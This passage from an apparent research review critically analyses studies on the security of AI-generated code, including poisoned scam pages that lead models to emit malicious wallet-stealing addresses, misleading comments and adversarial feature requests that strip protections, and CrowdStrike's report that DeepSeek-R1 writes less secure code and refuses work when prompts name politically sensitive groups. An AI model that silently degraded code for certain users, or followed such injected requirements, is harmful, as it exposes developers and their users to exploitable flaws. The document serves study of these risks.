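A remembered fix might satisfy a developer, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a company's private code, which has no published fix to remember. The corrected scores are better evidence of that, though they may still be too high if the agent recalled some fixes without leaving a visible trace. The ranking also predates Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, which led Veracode's October test.

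Agents that build a whole application don't have to fit their code into an existing project. Lunghi and colleagues measured a secure-and-functional rate of 38.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on BaxBench, which is higher than any agent's score on SusVibes. The tasks are too different for this to show that whole applications are safer.

### A wider range of flaws

Flood (2026), in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, tested many more kinds of code for the security consultancy IOActive. The study tested 27 configurations of models and coding tools with 730 prompts in 27 languages, worded like a developer's everyday requests. Automated detectors gave each output two points if it was secure, one if its protection was incomplete and none if it was vulnerable.

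Flood gives conflicting summary figures. It lists the average score as 58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8%, and the share of fully vulnerable outputs as 31.6% and 34.3%. Recalculating from the published results of all 27 configurations gives 59.8% and 34.3%.

Surprisingly, some older models scored higher than newer ones. StarCoder2, a small open model, scored 62.8%, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.9%. GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6. The older models may write safer code, but the scale gives no credit for code that works, and simple or unfinished programs may contain less for a detector to flag. So the study is better evidence about which flaws are common than about which model to choose.

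The share of vulnerable code varies widely by type of flaw. Outputs were vulnerable in 98.8% of tests for missing rate limits (caps on how many requests a visitor can send) and in 70.2% of tests for container security. For some memory errors, such as freeing the same memory twice, every output was secure. Some of this variation depends on what counts as a flaw, since none of the prompts mentioned security and a company may limit requests in another part of its system.

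In *The Security of LLM-Generated Code*, a master's thesis at the City University of New York, Gonzalez Ayala (2026) varied the human language of the request. The 100 prompts covered the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of web security risks. Each was written in eight languages, in both a literal version and one phrased as a developer would put it. Three models answered every version, producing 4,800 pieces of code. LLM judges scored each piece for correctness and security, and the two scores were only moderately correlated. Code that worked often contained an exploitable flaw. Because LLM judges vary widely in reliability, the results support this general pattern more than any exact rate.

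### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-5.4 running in Codex scored 78.7% in Flood's test and 21.8% in the Endor Labs ranking. Flood's detectors gave partial credit for security measures in answers to self-contained requests, whereas SusVibes asks for a change to a large project where the original developers once left a vulnerability. A model's security score depends on the tasks used to measure it. Benchmark designers also choose tasks where a particular mistake is possible. Much everyday code handles no untrusted input, so these rates don't measure the share of all machine-written code that is vulnerable.

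The programming language has a similar influence. About 15% of the Rust outputs in Flood's study were vulnerable. For Python, Flood gives both 33.7% and 43.4%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The prompts also set different tasks for different languages, which may explain some of the gap.

The measured rate of insecure code can vary with the detection method, even when the code stays the same. Human reviewers judged 39% of the programs in Firouzi and Ghafari's study insecure, but counting only a scanner's correct alerts would have given about 21% with Semgrep and 13% with CodeQL.

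One of the lowest recent figures comes from AppSec Santa's *AI Code Security Study 2026* (2026), which ran five scanners on 534 Python and JavaScript samples from six models and counted only the flaws it confirmed. It found flaws in 25.1% of the samples, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate at 19.1%. Confirmation removes false alarms but can't add flaws that every scanner missed, so the real rate for those samples is probably higher. The drop from Copilot's 40% in 2021 is not good evidence of progress, because the models, tasks and checks all changed.

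Broken code makes the same results look different again. For GPT-5.5 in Cursor, assuming that every solution marked secure also worked, the outcomes were:

- 24.0% worked and were secure
- 60.9% worked but were insecure
- 15.1% did not work

A writer could accurately report that 24% of the solutions were working and secure, that 61% were working but insecure, or that 72% of the working ones were insecure. Zhao and colleagues' 79.3% is the share of working solutions that were insecure, while Kabanov's 24% to 36%, as Lagonsin reports it, is the share of all solutions that were working and secure.

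Scores also vary by chance. Flood ran 20 models five times each on identical prompts, at a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random. A model's best and worst runs differed by 6.65 points on average, and GPT-4's scores ranged from 64% to 74%. In 13.8% of individual tests, the same model got full marks on one run and zero on another. A five-point change in a model's score after a prompt is reworded could therefore be due to chance if each version was run only once.

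Most of these figures come from firms that profit from concern about insecure code. Veracode sells scanners, and its July release ends by recommending its own products. Checkmarx, which sells code scanning, initiated and funded Kabanov's study, though it says The Weather Report kept full control of the design and conclusions. Endor Labs and IOActive also sell security products and services. Their commercial interest could influence which flaws these firms test and which averages they put in headlines. It probably doesn't explain the main finding, because SusVibes, which comes from university researchers, also found that most working solutions were insecure.

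### Scam addresses in answers to innocent requests

An honest request can also produce malicious code. In November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token. The script sent the user's private wallet key to a scam website, and the user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it. Nobody had tampered with the prompt. Scammers had spread documentation for their fake service across popular developer sites, where people and collectors of training data could find it.

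*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers found 28,570 pages that were still accessible in two databases of known scam addresses. They used language models to turn the text of these pages into programming requests that showed no sign of bad intent but could plausibly lead to the pages. They gave these requests to the models under test and ran three automated detectors on the web addresses in the resulting code, which they counted as malicious if any detector raised an alert. Three of the researchers reviewed the requests that had produced malicious code to make sure that a developer could have sent them.

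Across four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3), an average of 4.24% of the generated code contained a malicious web address. Every prompt was modelled on a scam page, so this rate does not represent everyday use. One of the two databases covers cryptocurrency and related services, and a developer who never works on these subjects would presumably face a much lower risk. However, the measurement covers only web addresses and misses any other malicious content.

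The researchers then kept the 1,377 prompts that had led all four models to produce malicious code and tested them on seven models released in 2025. These models produced malicious code in response to between 12.9% and 47.3% of the prompts, with significantly lower rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 than for the others. Young and Moody cite an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 1,559 prompts and rates of 12.7% to 43.8%.

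The benchmark consists entirely of prompts on which all four models failed, so its results don't show that the newer models are three to eleven times worse than the older ones. The failures were concentrated on certain requests. If every prompt had carried the same 4.24% risk and the models had failed independently, all four would have failed together on 0.0424⁴ of the prompts, or about three in a million, but the team found 1,377 such prompts.

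For a newer model, let S mean that a prompt belongs to the selected group and M that the code contains a malicious address. The model's rate over the original, unselected prompts is

P(M) = P(S) × P(M | S) + P(not S) × P(M | not S)

The benchmark measures only P(M | S), how often a model fails on the selected prompts. If 2% of the original prompts were selected, and a newer model failed on 40% of those but only 1% of the rest, its overall failure rate would be 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 1.8%. That is less than half of the older models' 4.24%.

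The selection also means that a newer model's 40% failure rate doesn't show that it is safer than the four older models. Those models failed on 100% of these prompts by construction. Models choose tokens partly by chance, and some prompts got into the set because all four models happened to fail at once. If Chen and colleagues had run the same prompts again, the older models would probably have failed less often too. The benchmark can compare the seven newer models with one another, and it shows that the problem persisted in 2025. A fair comparison with the older models would require running both groups on the original prompts.

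## Can the wording of a prompt make the code less secure?

### Political terms in the prompt

Researchers can measure how often a model writes insecure code for ordinary requests, then change a few words and measure again. The security firm CrowdStrike did this with DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model from January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as database access and cryptography. Each task came with a system prompt, a standing instruction normally written by an application's developer rather than its user. The prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and CrowdStrike varied the end of that sentence without changing what the code had to do. One version added that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. Others mentioned a healthcare provider,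 Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

CrowdStrike ran each of 50 tasks five times with each of 121 prompt versions, producing 30,250 outputs per model. An LLM judge scored each output from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

DeepSeek-R1's outputs were vulnerable 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike says politically sensitive topics raise the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities by "up to 50%". That is a relative increase, and it is slightly overstated, since the rise from 19% to 27.2% is 43% in relative terms. The absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points.

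Some of that difference may be due to the control system and not to Tibet. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* relays a Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's tests, in which 22.8% of the code for an industrial control system had flaws when the request named no group. The same report gives 42.1% for code meant for the Islamic State. The rate for Tibet is only 4.4 points above the 22.8% baseline, and that gap is a rough estimate because the two publications may not have counted flaws in the same way.

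Uren (2025), in the Lawfare newsletter *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of "cherry-picking particularly egregious results". CrowdStrike had published a rate for one very specific scenario, but none for Taiwan or Hong Kong, or for Tibet without the control system.

A rough calculation supports the suspicion. Each version produced 50 × 5 = 250 outputs, so the 27.2% for Tibet is 68 programs, against 47 or 48 at baseline. If the added words had no effect and every output were independent, a rise this large would still occur by chance in about one version in 60, or about two of the roughly 120 altered versions. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence if CrowdStrike chose it because it was high. The 42.1% for the Islamic State is much harder to explain by chance, even though DeepSeek-R1 refused 61% of those requests, which left fewer programs to judge.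 CrowdStrike also states that mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but it doesn't publish the rates behind that statement or explain how it allowed for the number of comparisons.

The LLM judge is a smaller worry. A human annotator scored 85 of the responses, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Suppose the judge flags a share s of the vulnerable programs and, by mistake, a share f of the sound ones. Then

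measured difference = (s − f) × true difference

Because s − f is below 1, errors of this kind shrink a real difference and can't create a false one. The judge's errors could create a false difference only if the political terms affected the judge, for instance by appearing in a comment or page title in the code. CrowdStrike doesn't report hiding these terms from the judge.

Other behaviour suggests that political training affected the model's coding. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of coding requests for Falun Gong, which the Western models almost always answered. In some of these cases, it planned the complete program in its written reasoning and then gave a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the raw model without outside filters, so the refusals came from the model's weights. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked the model for a website for a Uyghur community group. Every attempt had severe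 vulnerabilities, and 35% stored passwords with insecure hashing or none. CrowdStrike found much milder flaws in a comparable site for a football fan club, but gives no counts.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the pattern. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese law, which requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and that the model came to associate certain names with something bad, which may then have affected its code. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this kind of side effect, where training on a narrow subject changes behaviour in unrelated areas. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code deliberately. Tom's Hardware lists three possible explanations: deliberate sabotage, extra care for American customers, and a shortage of good training material from places like Tibet.

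It would be easy to test whether a shortage of material explains the result. Apart from the United States, every place on CrowdStrike's list is politically sensitive in China, so the experiment can't distinguish a sensitive place from an unfamiliar one. Prompts that mention less familiar places without that sensitivity, such as Paraguay or Malawi, would help. The Western models' rates with the same additions, which CrowdStrike leaves out, would also help.

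Some readers claimed much more than the data support. An average difference of eight points, or possibly four, is not evidence of intent. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the model's efficacy "declined dramatically" and linked the finding to cyber espionage. A US congressman told Politico that the research showed the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security, a claim Uren considered not entirely justified on technical grounds.

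### Personal details, typos and missing phrases

Irrelevant information about the user seems to matter less for security. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B the same programming problems with 18 descriptions of the developer, which varied in nationality, gender and experience. Up to 65% of responses contained some sign of these details, such as a greeting in the developer's supposed language. Gemini's correctness fell by 1.54 points on average, while GPT-OSS's rose by 3.4 to 5.7. Across more than 35,000 programs, security did not vary systematically with the description.

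That result is less reassuring than its size suggests, because the tasks were puzzles from programming competitions, which seldom involve databases, passwords or web pages. Few of the programs could have contained a serious flaw under any wording, so the test was unlikely to show a difference between wordings.

Typos in a prompt can have a large effect on the security of the generated code. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made small random edits to prompts from CWEval, a benchmark that pairs each task with a functional test and a security test. They went through each prompt token by token, trying 18 edits per token: six that changed one letter, six that changed three, and six that swapped in a similar token. The main tests used three open code models and five programming languages.

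In one case, a stray letter added to a word unrelated to security led DeepSeek-Coder-33B to drop a check from code that unpacks an archive into a folder. Without the check, a malicious archive can write files elsewhere on the computer. Random token selection can't explain the change, because the models always took the most probable token. When the researchers ran the unedited prompts three times each, the verdict varied in only 2 of 324 cases. In a further test with random selection and ten outputs per prompt, the edits affected a similar number of flaw types.

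Edits sometimes made the code more secure. On one task, several typos led Qwen3-Coder to add an input check it had omitted. Overall, the edits did more harm than good, especially for the two older models. But most tokens were sensitive to only a few of the 18 edits, so one typo will usually leave the code as secure or insecure as it would have been. Sternfeld and colleagues couldn't test the leading closed models, but they saw comparable effects in GPT-OSS-120B.

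They also trained simple classifiers to predict, before a model had written any code, whether its program would be both functional and secure. The classifiers used the long lists of numbers that the model's layers produce as it reads the prompt. The researchers report the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.753 for flaws in handling untrusted input and 0.674 for poor settings, such as a weak algorithm. One plausible explanation is that a model determines early whether a function will contain a check, since that affects the function's whole structure, but determines a single setting only when it reaches that point in the code. The researchers sorted the flaws into the two groups by hand, so this explanation needs an independent test.

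The effect of deleting words from a prompt is less clear. *The Language of Security* deletes one grammatical part at a time from 150 prompts, producing 4,320 shortened versions for each of three programming languages. It reports that most deletions made no difference to security. In its table for Python, the share of vulnerable code rises slightly after deletions, from 40.7% to 45.5% for Qwen 2.5, from 38.0% to 45.2% for Phi-4, and from 37.3% to 39.1% for Athene-V2. However, the accompanying text describes the change as a decrease.

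Even the increase may not be real. A long prompt has more parts to delete, so it contributes more shortened versions than a short one. If long prompts tend to describe riskier tasks, the average would rise even if the deletions had no effect. The same problem affects the paper's most striking result, that deletions late in a Python prompt led to vulnerable code in up to 100% of cases. Only long prompts have a sixth or seventh sentence, and the paper compares deletions of those sentences with all other deletions, not with the same prompts left whole.

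*Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* presents each of its 165 tasks at four levels of clarity, keeping the length similar and leaving out any advice on security. The clearest version reads like an expert's specification, while the vaguest reads like a beginner's request and sometimes contradicts itself. The vaguer versions led to more insecure code, but they also contain less information, so the effect isn't purely due to wording. If a prompt doesn't specify what kind of input to expect, the model may write code for the wrong kind.

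*When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025) found that models kept introducing certain security flaws into Chrome browser extensions even when the requests were reworded. The paper attributes these flaws to the models' poor understanding of Chrome's security model. Telling the models to work "correctly and securely" was not enough, but spelling out specific security requirements could help.

### Misleading comments

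Code models also read comments, the notes programmers leave in code for each other. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested whether misleading comments could undo SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, three of the security methods Dai and colleagues examined.

- **SVEN** trains a short series of numerical vectors, called a prefix, which goes in front of the prompt and shifts the model's choice of tokens. The model's own weights stay the same. One prefix favours secure code and another favours vulnerable code.
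- **SafeCoder** trains small sets of extra weights for the model. Its security data consist of 465 examples covering 23 CWE types, mixed with general instructions so that the model keeps its other skills.
- **PromSec** needs no access to the model's weights. A scanner checks the model's code, and if it finds a flaw, a separate neural network repairs a graph of the program. PromSec derives a new prompt from the repaired code and tries again, until the scanner finds nothing or the attempts run out.

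GPT-4o produced the altered prompts. In one set, the comments recommended bad security practice instead of good. In another, GPT-4o replaced the technical description with an informal question from a student. Tessa and colleagues present the student version as a test of natural phrasing, but they had asked GPT-4o for a question that could plausibly lead a model to write the vulnerability. The question is therefore not a neutral paraphrase, and a drop in security doesn't show that informal language is dangerous.

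The first round used each method's original tests, in which code counts as secure if a scanner finds no flaw. With misleading comments, SVEN's secure rate fell by about 13 points, from a baseline of 93.7% on a mid-sized model. SafeCoder's fell from 89.0% to 80.6%. With the student questions, SVEN's rate fell by about 9 points and SafeCoder's by 2.7.

With SVEN's other prefix, which favours vulnerable code, misleading comments raised the secure rate from 35.2% to 46.3%. The two prefixes' rates moved towards each other, whereas both should have fallen if the models had simply followed the bad advice. This suggests that the unfamiliar text weakened the influence of whichever prefix was in use.

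PromSec's rate rose from 88% to 95% with misleading comments, and to as much as 98% with other changes, including pages of code that did nothing. Tessa and colleagues suggest that messier input triggers more rounds of repair. They also distrust the result because PromSec's score came only from Bandit, and code that does very little can pass Bandit's checks.

The second round tested all three methods on CodeSecEval, whose unit tests check both function and security. The reported results also included a "consensus" rate, the share of programs that pass CodeQL, Bandit, a GPT-4o judge and the unit tests.

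| Share of expected outputs that pass | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, original prompts | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Unit tests, original prompts | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Unit tests, misleading comments | 1.3% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Unit tests, student questions | 2.1% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| "Consensus", original prompts | 7.0% | 10.2% | 15.5% |
| "Consensus", misleading comments | 9.3% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
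| "Consensus", student questions | 3.4% | 4.3% | 15.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, the true secure-and-functional rates "collapse to 3 to 17%" under attack (the last two rows of the table). But the consensus rates were already between 7.0% and 15.5% on the original prompts. Two of the six rates rose under attack, and a third, for PromSec, barely changed. The figures look like a collapse only when compared with the CodeQL scores, and most of that gap already existed with the original prompts.

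The consensus rates also can't be what the paper says they are. If a program has to pass four checks, the share that passes all of them can't exceed the share that passes the hardest one:

P(all four) ≤ P(unit tests)

A model's consensus rate can't be higher than its unit-test pass rate, but all nine consensus rates in the table are. SafeCoder, for example, has a consensus rate of 10.2% but passed the unit tests only 3.0% of the time. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the consensus rates are within a tenth of a percentage point of the rates based on GPT-4o's verdicts, so the calculation seems to have left out the unit tests.

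The unit-test rows are better evidence. All six rates fell there, though they were already very low. Tessa and colleagues expected 670 outputs each from SVEN and SafeCoder. On that basis, misleading comments reduced SVEN's successes from about 39 programs to about 9, and SafeCoder's from about 20 to 19. PromSec had the largest decline, because the share of its outputs that didn't work rose from 60.0% to 70.8%.

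Missing outputs explain part of the rest. The audit counts an empty answer as a failure. With student questions, SafeCoder produced code only 45.7% of the time, down from 73.4%, and its CodeQL score fell from 64.8% to 37.3%, which the paper treats as a sharp loss of security. Among the programs SafeCoder produced, the share that passed CodeQL fell from 88% to 82%. A developer would notice an empty answer at once, unlike a hidden vulnerability.

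### Requirements that compete with security

The audit used old and mostly small models: CodeGen (at most 6.1 billion parameters), CodeLlama-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. These models wrote so little secure, working code that an attack could hardly reduce the amount. *Usability as a Weapon* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1-chat, GPT-5.2-chat, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. In its scenario, an outsider posts a feature request on a software project's public page, and a developer gives it to a code model. The request adds a requirement that sounds like ordinary product feedback and doesn't mention a vulnerability.

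The study used 75 tasks covering 25 CWE types. On the original versions, the models wrote code that was both secure and functional for 49.3% to 73.3% of tasks. For each task that a model had solved securely, another language model wrote extra requirements. The attack succeeded if the new program still did the original job but had lost its protection. This happened in 56% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of requirement. GPT-5.2-chat's rate of secure and functional code fell from 72.0% to between 1.4% and 30.7%.

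The top of that range includes requirements that explicitly put convenience ahead of security, so strongly that no program could fully satisfy both. A model that responds with insecure code has arguably done what the developer asked, though ideally it would also have included a warning. When a secure program could also have met the requirements, the attack succeeded in 56% to 86% of cases.

The attackers also had up to three rounds and needed only one success. For one kind of requirement, the success rate averaged 51% after the first round and 84% after the third. An outsider who can't see the resulting code would find it harder to search this way. Requirements that worked against one model didn't always work against another. On the 33 tasks that all four models had originally solved securely, the success rate on a second model ranged from 5% to more than 87%.

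The experiment lacks a control for the effect of changing the prompt at all. It includes only tasks that a model had solved securely, so any change in the results had to be for the worse. The typo experiments show that even meaningless edits break some secure answers, and three rounds give three chances for that to happen. Li and colleagues could have measured this effect by adding harmless requirements to the same tasks, with the same number of attempts, and subtracted the resulting losses from the total. The remaining effect would probably still be large, since few individual typos changed the outcome in Python, the language of the main tests here. But the 56% to 98% range measures the whole loss, and the content of the requirements may account for only part of it.

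Li and colleagues think the models neglect security because it is usually unstated, while the new requirement is explicit. That fits the finding that spelling out security requirements can help. They didn't test this explanation directly, as they could have, for example, by stating the security requirement alongside the new one.

### Asking for the flaw

A user can also ask directly for vulnerable code. Teachers need it for exercises, and companies need it to test their scanners, so agreeing to write it isn't necessarily a failure of the model's safeguards. The danger is that the user, who knows about the flaw, passes the program on to somebody who doesn't. Requests for malicious code raise different questions about refusal.

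Bosnak, Moslemi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Vulnerability Generation with LLMs*, asked three small open models, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, to write vulnerable C programs. They built 2,040 prompts from a template and had Gemini 1.5 derive another 1,250 from existing vulnerable programs. Some prompts named the flaw, while others only described insecure behaviour. The researchers checked each generated program with ESBMC, a static analysis tool, and counted it as correct if it compiled and contained the requested type of flaw.

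The abstract highlights a 98.6% success rate for Gemma on buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. That is 424 out of 430, but the 430 are only the outputs in which ESBMC found some flaw. Programs that didn't compile, or had no detectable flaw, are left out. Adding up the paper's results for all flaw types and dividing by all 2,040 template prompts gives much lower rates:

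| Template prompts | Qwen2 | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled, with some flaw | 52% | 35% | 59% |
| Compiled, with the requested flaw | 39% | 21% | 47% |

The paper's text describes Qwen2 as the most reliable of the three, at 39.2%, but its tables give a higher figure for Gemma. On the prompts derived from real code, the rates for the requested flaw were 26%, 10% and 21%. How a prompt described the user and whether it named the flaw made some difference. The effect of naming the flaw reversed between the two sets of prompts, so neither result looks like a general rule.

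The models were much better at producing some requested flaws than others. When asked for a use-after-free error, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, they rarely produced one. They often wrote a different flaw instead, such as a buffer overflow from unchecked keyboard input. Gemma did this 91 times in response to prompts about arithmetic overflow.

This makes it hard to tell how much effect the request had. If a model writes code that doesn't check its input even when asked for something else, it may also do so when nobody asks for a flaw. Bosnak and colleagues didn't request the same programs without asking for a vulnerability, so some of their successes may be mistakes the models would have made anyway. They compiled the programs but didn't test whether anyone could exploit them.

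Çetin and Bıyıklı (2026), at Sabancı University in Istanbul, ran the generated programs in *Evaluating the efficacy of large language models for automated vulnerable code generation*. They asked GPT-4o, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-R1 for small Python web applications with deliberate flaws, to see whether the results could be used to test code analysers. They requested 270 applications from each model, covering 27 CWE types. GPT-4o refused 33 of the requests, and the other two models refused none.

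The abstract reports that the requested flaw was present in 74.8% of cases for GPT-4o, 81.9% for Grok-2 and 93% for DeepSeek-R1. It then says that the rates "fell to 58.9%, 48.9%, and 49.6%" among applications that ran correctly. Read literally, this means that working applications were much less likely to contain the flaw. But 58.9% of the 187 GPT-4o applications that ran isn't a whole number of programs, and neither are the corresponding figures for the other models. All three percentages do give whole numbers, allowing for rounding, as shares of the original 270:

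| Applications out of 270 | GPT-4o | Grok-2 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model produced code | 237 | 270 | 270 |
| Contained the requested flaw | 202 | 221 | 251 |
| Ran | 187 | 163 | 149 |
| Ran and contained the requested flaw | 159 | 132 | 134 |

On this reading, 85% of GPT-4o's working applications contained the requested flaw, as did 81% of Grok-2's and 90% of DeepSeek-R1's. These rates are close to those for all the code each model produced, so applications that ran were about as likely to be vulnerable as the rest. The main obstacle to producing a working application with the flaw was getting the application to run.

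GPT-4o refused the most requests but still delivered the most working applications with the requested flaw, because more of its code ran. Outright requests for a flaw succeeded only 49% to 59% of the time. On SusVibes, where the prompts don't ask for a flaw, about 61% of GPT-5.5's solutions in Cursor worked but were insecure. The tasks are very different, and SusVibes accepts only secure solutions, whereas Çetin and Bıyıklı required one particular flaw. Still, developers who don't ask for vulnerable code can receive it about as often as those who do.

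## How can an output be judged malicious?

Çetin and Bıyıklı knew which flaw they had asked for, so they could look for it in the code. Malicious code has no equivalent defect, so a flaw scanner may find nothing wrong with it. In Veracode's tests, a function passes the cryptography check if attackers can't break its encryption. Well-written ransomware would pass too, since strong encryption keeps victims from recovering their files.

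As with the administration tool, the code may not reveal its purpose. A backup tool and a file-locking program can both encrypt everything in a folder, but they differ in who holds the key and whether the owner agreed. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, which introduces an AI agent for analysing suspicious files, notes that malware classification "lacks a computable validator". Because no program can settle whether a file is malicious, the final check on a verdict is expert review. Some features also appear in both malicious and legitimate software. For example, both malware authors and video game companies protect their code against reverse engineering.

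### Looking malicious, running and doing harm

The file-locking program looks malicious if a reader or a tool concludes from its text that it is meant to lock somebody's files. This judgment doesn't show whether the program runs or whether it achieves a harmful effect, which here means making the files on a test machine unreadable.

Code can do harm without looking malicious. The script that cost a ChatGPT user $2,500 looked like an ordinary trading script, apart from one web address.

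Most checks cover only part of what makes an output malicious. Experts and LLM judges usually assess how code looks, while a sandbox shows whether it runs and some of what it does. *Breaking the Code* is the only collection in Young and Moody's review that tests compliance, harmfulness, syntax and execution as separate stages.

### Expert reading

For *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (2023), Aonzo, Han and colleagues built an online game in which 38 experts and 72 novices judged 20 Windows programs, 11 of them malicious, from reports of their contents and behaviour. Experts got 16.1 right on average and novices 13.7. Nobody got all 20, and the five experts with at least ten years' experience each made two or three mistakes.

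Experts had more trouble with harmless software. On average they misjudged 2.3 of the nine harmless programs (26%) and 1.7 of the 11 malicious ones (15%). More than 60% of the experts misjudged one harmless program, a tool written by the researchers to open websites when the user presses certain keys. To do this, it has to monitor the keyboard, as spyware that records typing does.

Aonzo and colleagues deliberately chose programs of varying difficulty, and players had an hour for all 20 and lost points for each type of information they consulted, so the 80% isn't a general accuracy rate for experts. Someone reviewing a model's output usually has readable source code and the request that produced it. The request helps, but it can also bias the reviewer. A reviewer who knows that the user asked for spyware might call a harmless remote-support tool spyware, based more on the prompt than on the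 code.

Experts can be more thorough by fully reverse engineering a program to work out what each part does. Microsoft's *Project Ire* page calls this the gold standard but describes it as slow and expensive. It is hardly practical for a study with thousands of outputs.

### LLM judges

Some studies use one language model to check the output of others. In an experiment on disguised requests with 15,732 prompts, Lazo, Jelodar and Razavi-Far (2026), in *LLM Security and Safety*, used Llama, DeepSeek and Kimi to generate code and Claude to verify it.

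In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on packages, the bundles of code that developers download and reuse. Each model judged the same 103 files, 10 of them malicious, under up to 15 combinations of prompting method and randomness setting. The models seldom missed malware, with recall below 0.5 in only 1.6% of the combinations, but precision was below 0.5 in 51%, meaning that most alerts in those combinations were false.

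The paper combines precision P and recall R into one score, F1 = 2PR / (P + R). GPT-4.1 averaged 0.99 and the weakest model 0.40. A judge that flagged all 103 files would have a precision of 10/103 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.18 (the paper reports 0.14). When the prompt included a few worked examples, 11 of the 13 models scored between 0.14 and 0.22, about the same as flagging every file. With another prompting method, Qwen-3 Coder's score went from 0 to 1 when only the randomness setting changed. A study that names its judge but not the judge's prompt and settings therefore omits important information.

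Precision also depends on the share of programs that are malicious. If a judge catches 95% of malicious programs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, 95% of its alerts are correct when half the programs are malicious. With ten harmless programs for each malicious one, as in this test, 66% of its alerts are correct. At the ratio of 73 to 1 that Ryan and colleagues estimate for the main Python package index, 21% are correct. Code that models write in response to malicious requests probably contains a much higher share of malicious programs, so the precision figures for packages don't apply to it.

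The types of mistake are more likely to carry over. In a second test, Ryan and colleagues asked the models to name the specific signs that made a package malicious. The models missed 29% of the cases where code ran system commands, which are visible in the text, and 88% of decoy features, which are meant to make a package look legitimate. Ryan and colleagues observe that a model can't tell a legitimate feature from a harmful one if the code does what its documentation describes.

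Function names can also mislead a judge. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a malicious file with a function whose name suggested it removed a network driver, although it did something else. Microsoft's agent noticed the mismatch, but the company warns that suggestive text can steer a language model's verdict. A less careful judge might label empty functions malicious because of their alarming names.

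Microsoft's agent also has tools for reverse-engineering programs. On a public set of Windows drivers, it reached a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83. On nearly 4,000 files that no other automated tool at Microsoft could classify, its precision was 0.89 but its recall was only 0.26, so it missed about three-quarters of the malware.

Language models used as judges do not always return a verdict. Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, had five language models sort 6,675 prompts into requests for working code and requests for information. The company hosting one of the models blocked 123 of the prompts under its content policy. Of these, 115 came from a single collection, where they made up 22% of the prompts. Leaving out such prompts could skew a result, because they are not a random sample.

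### How MalwareBench checked its judges

*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares LLM judges with human experts. It introduces MalwareBench, a set of 3,520 disguised requests for malicious code. Three experts labelled 300 of the models' answers, first for whether the model had refused and then for quality, from 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (a detailed, harmful answer with well-developed code). The study then compared three LLM judges' labels with the experts' majority label.

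| Share of the 300 answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 67.67% | 53.00% | 40.33% |
| Looser match | 80.33% | 67.33% | 69.33% |
| "Consistency" | 89.67% | 74.00% | 87.00% |
| False negatives | 7.33% | 24.67% | 3.00% |
| False positives | 3.00% | 1.33% | 10.00% |

The agreement rates of about 80% for GPT-4o and 67% to 69% for the other two judges use the looser match, which requires only that the judge's quality score fall in the same half of the scale as the experts' score. A 3 therefore counts as agreeing with a 4, although a 3 means brief, flawed code and a 4 means well-developed code. That distinction is needed to estimate how often models write usable malware, and GPT-4o's score matched the experts' exactly only about two-thirds of the time. Even a 4 is a judgement from reading the code, since neither the judges nor the experts were required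 to run it.

The paper doesn't define "consistency", but the last three rows add up to 100% for every judge. The third row is therefore probably agreement on refusal alone, and the last two rows are shares of all 300 answers, not error rates in the usual sense.

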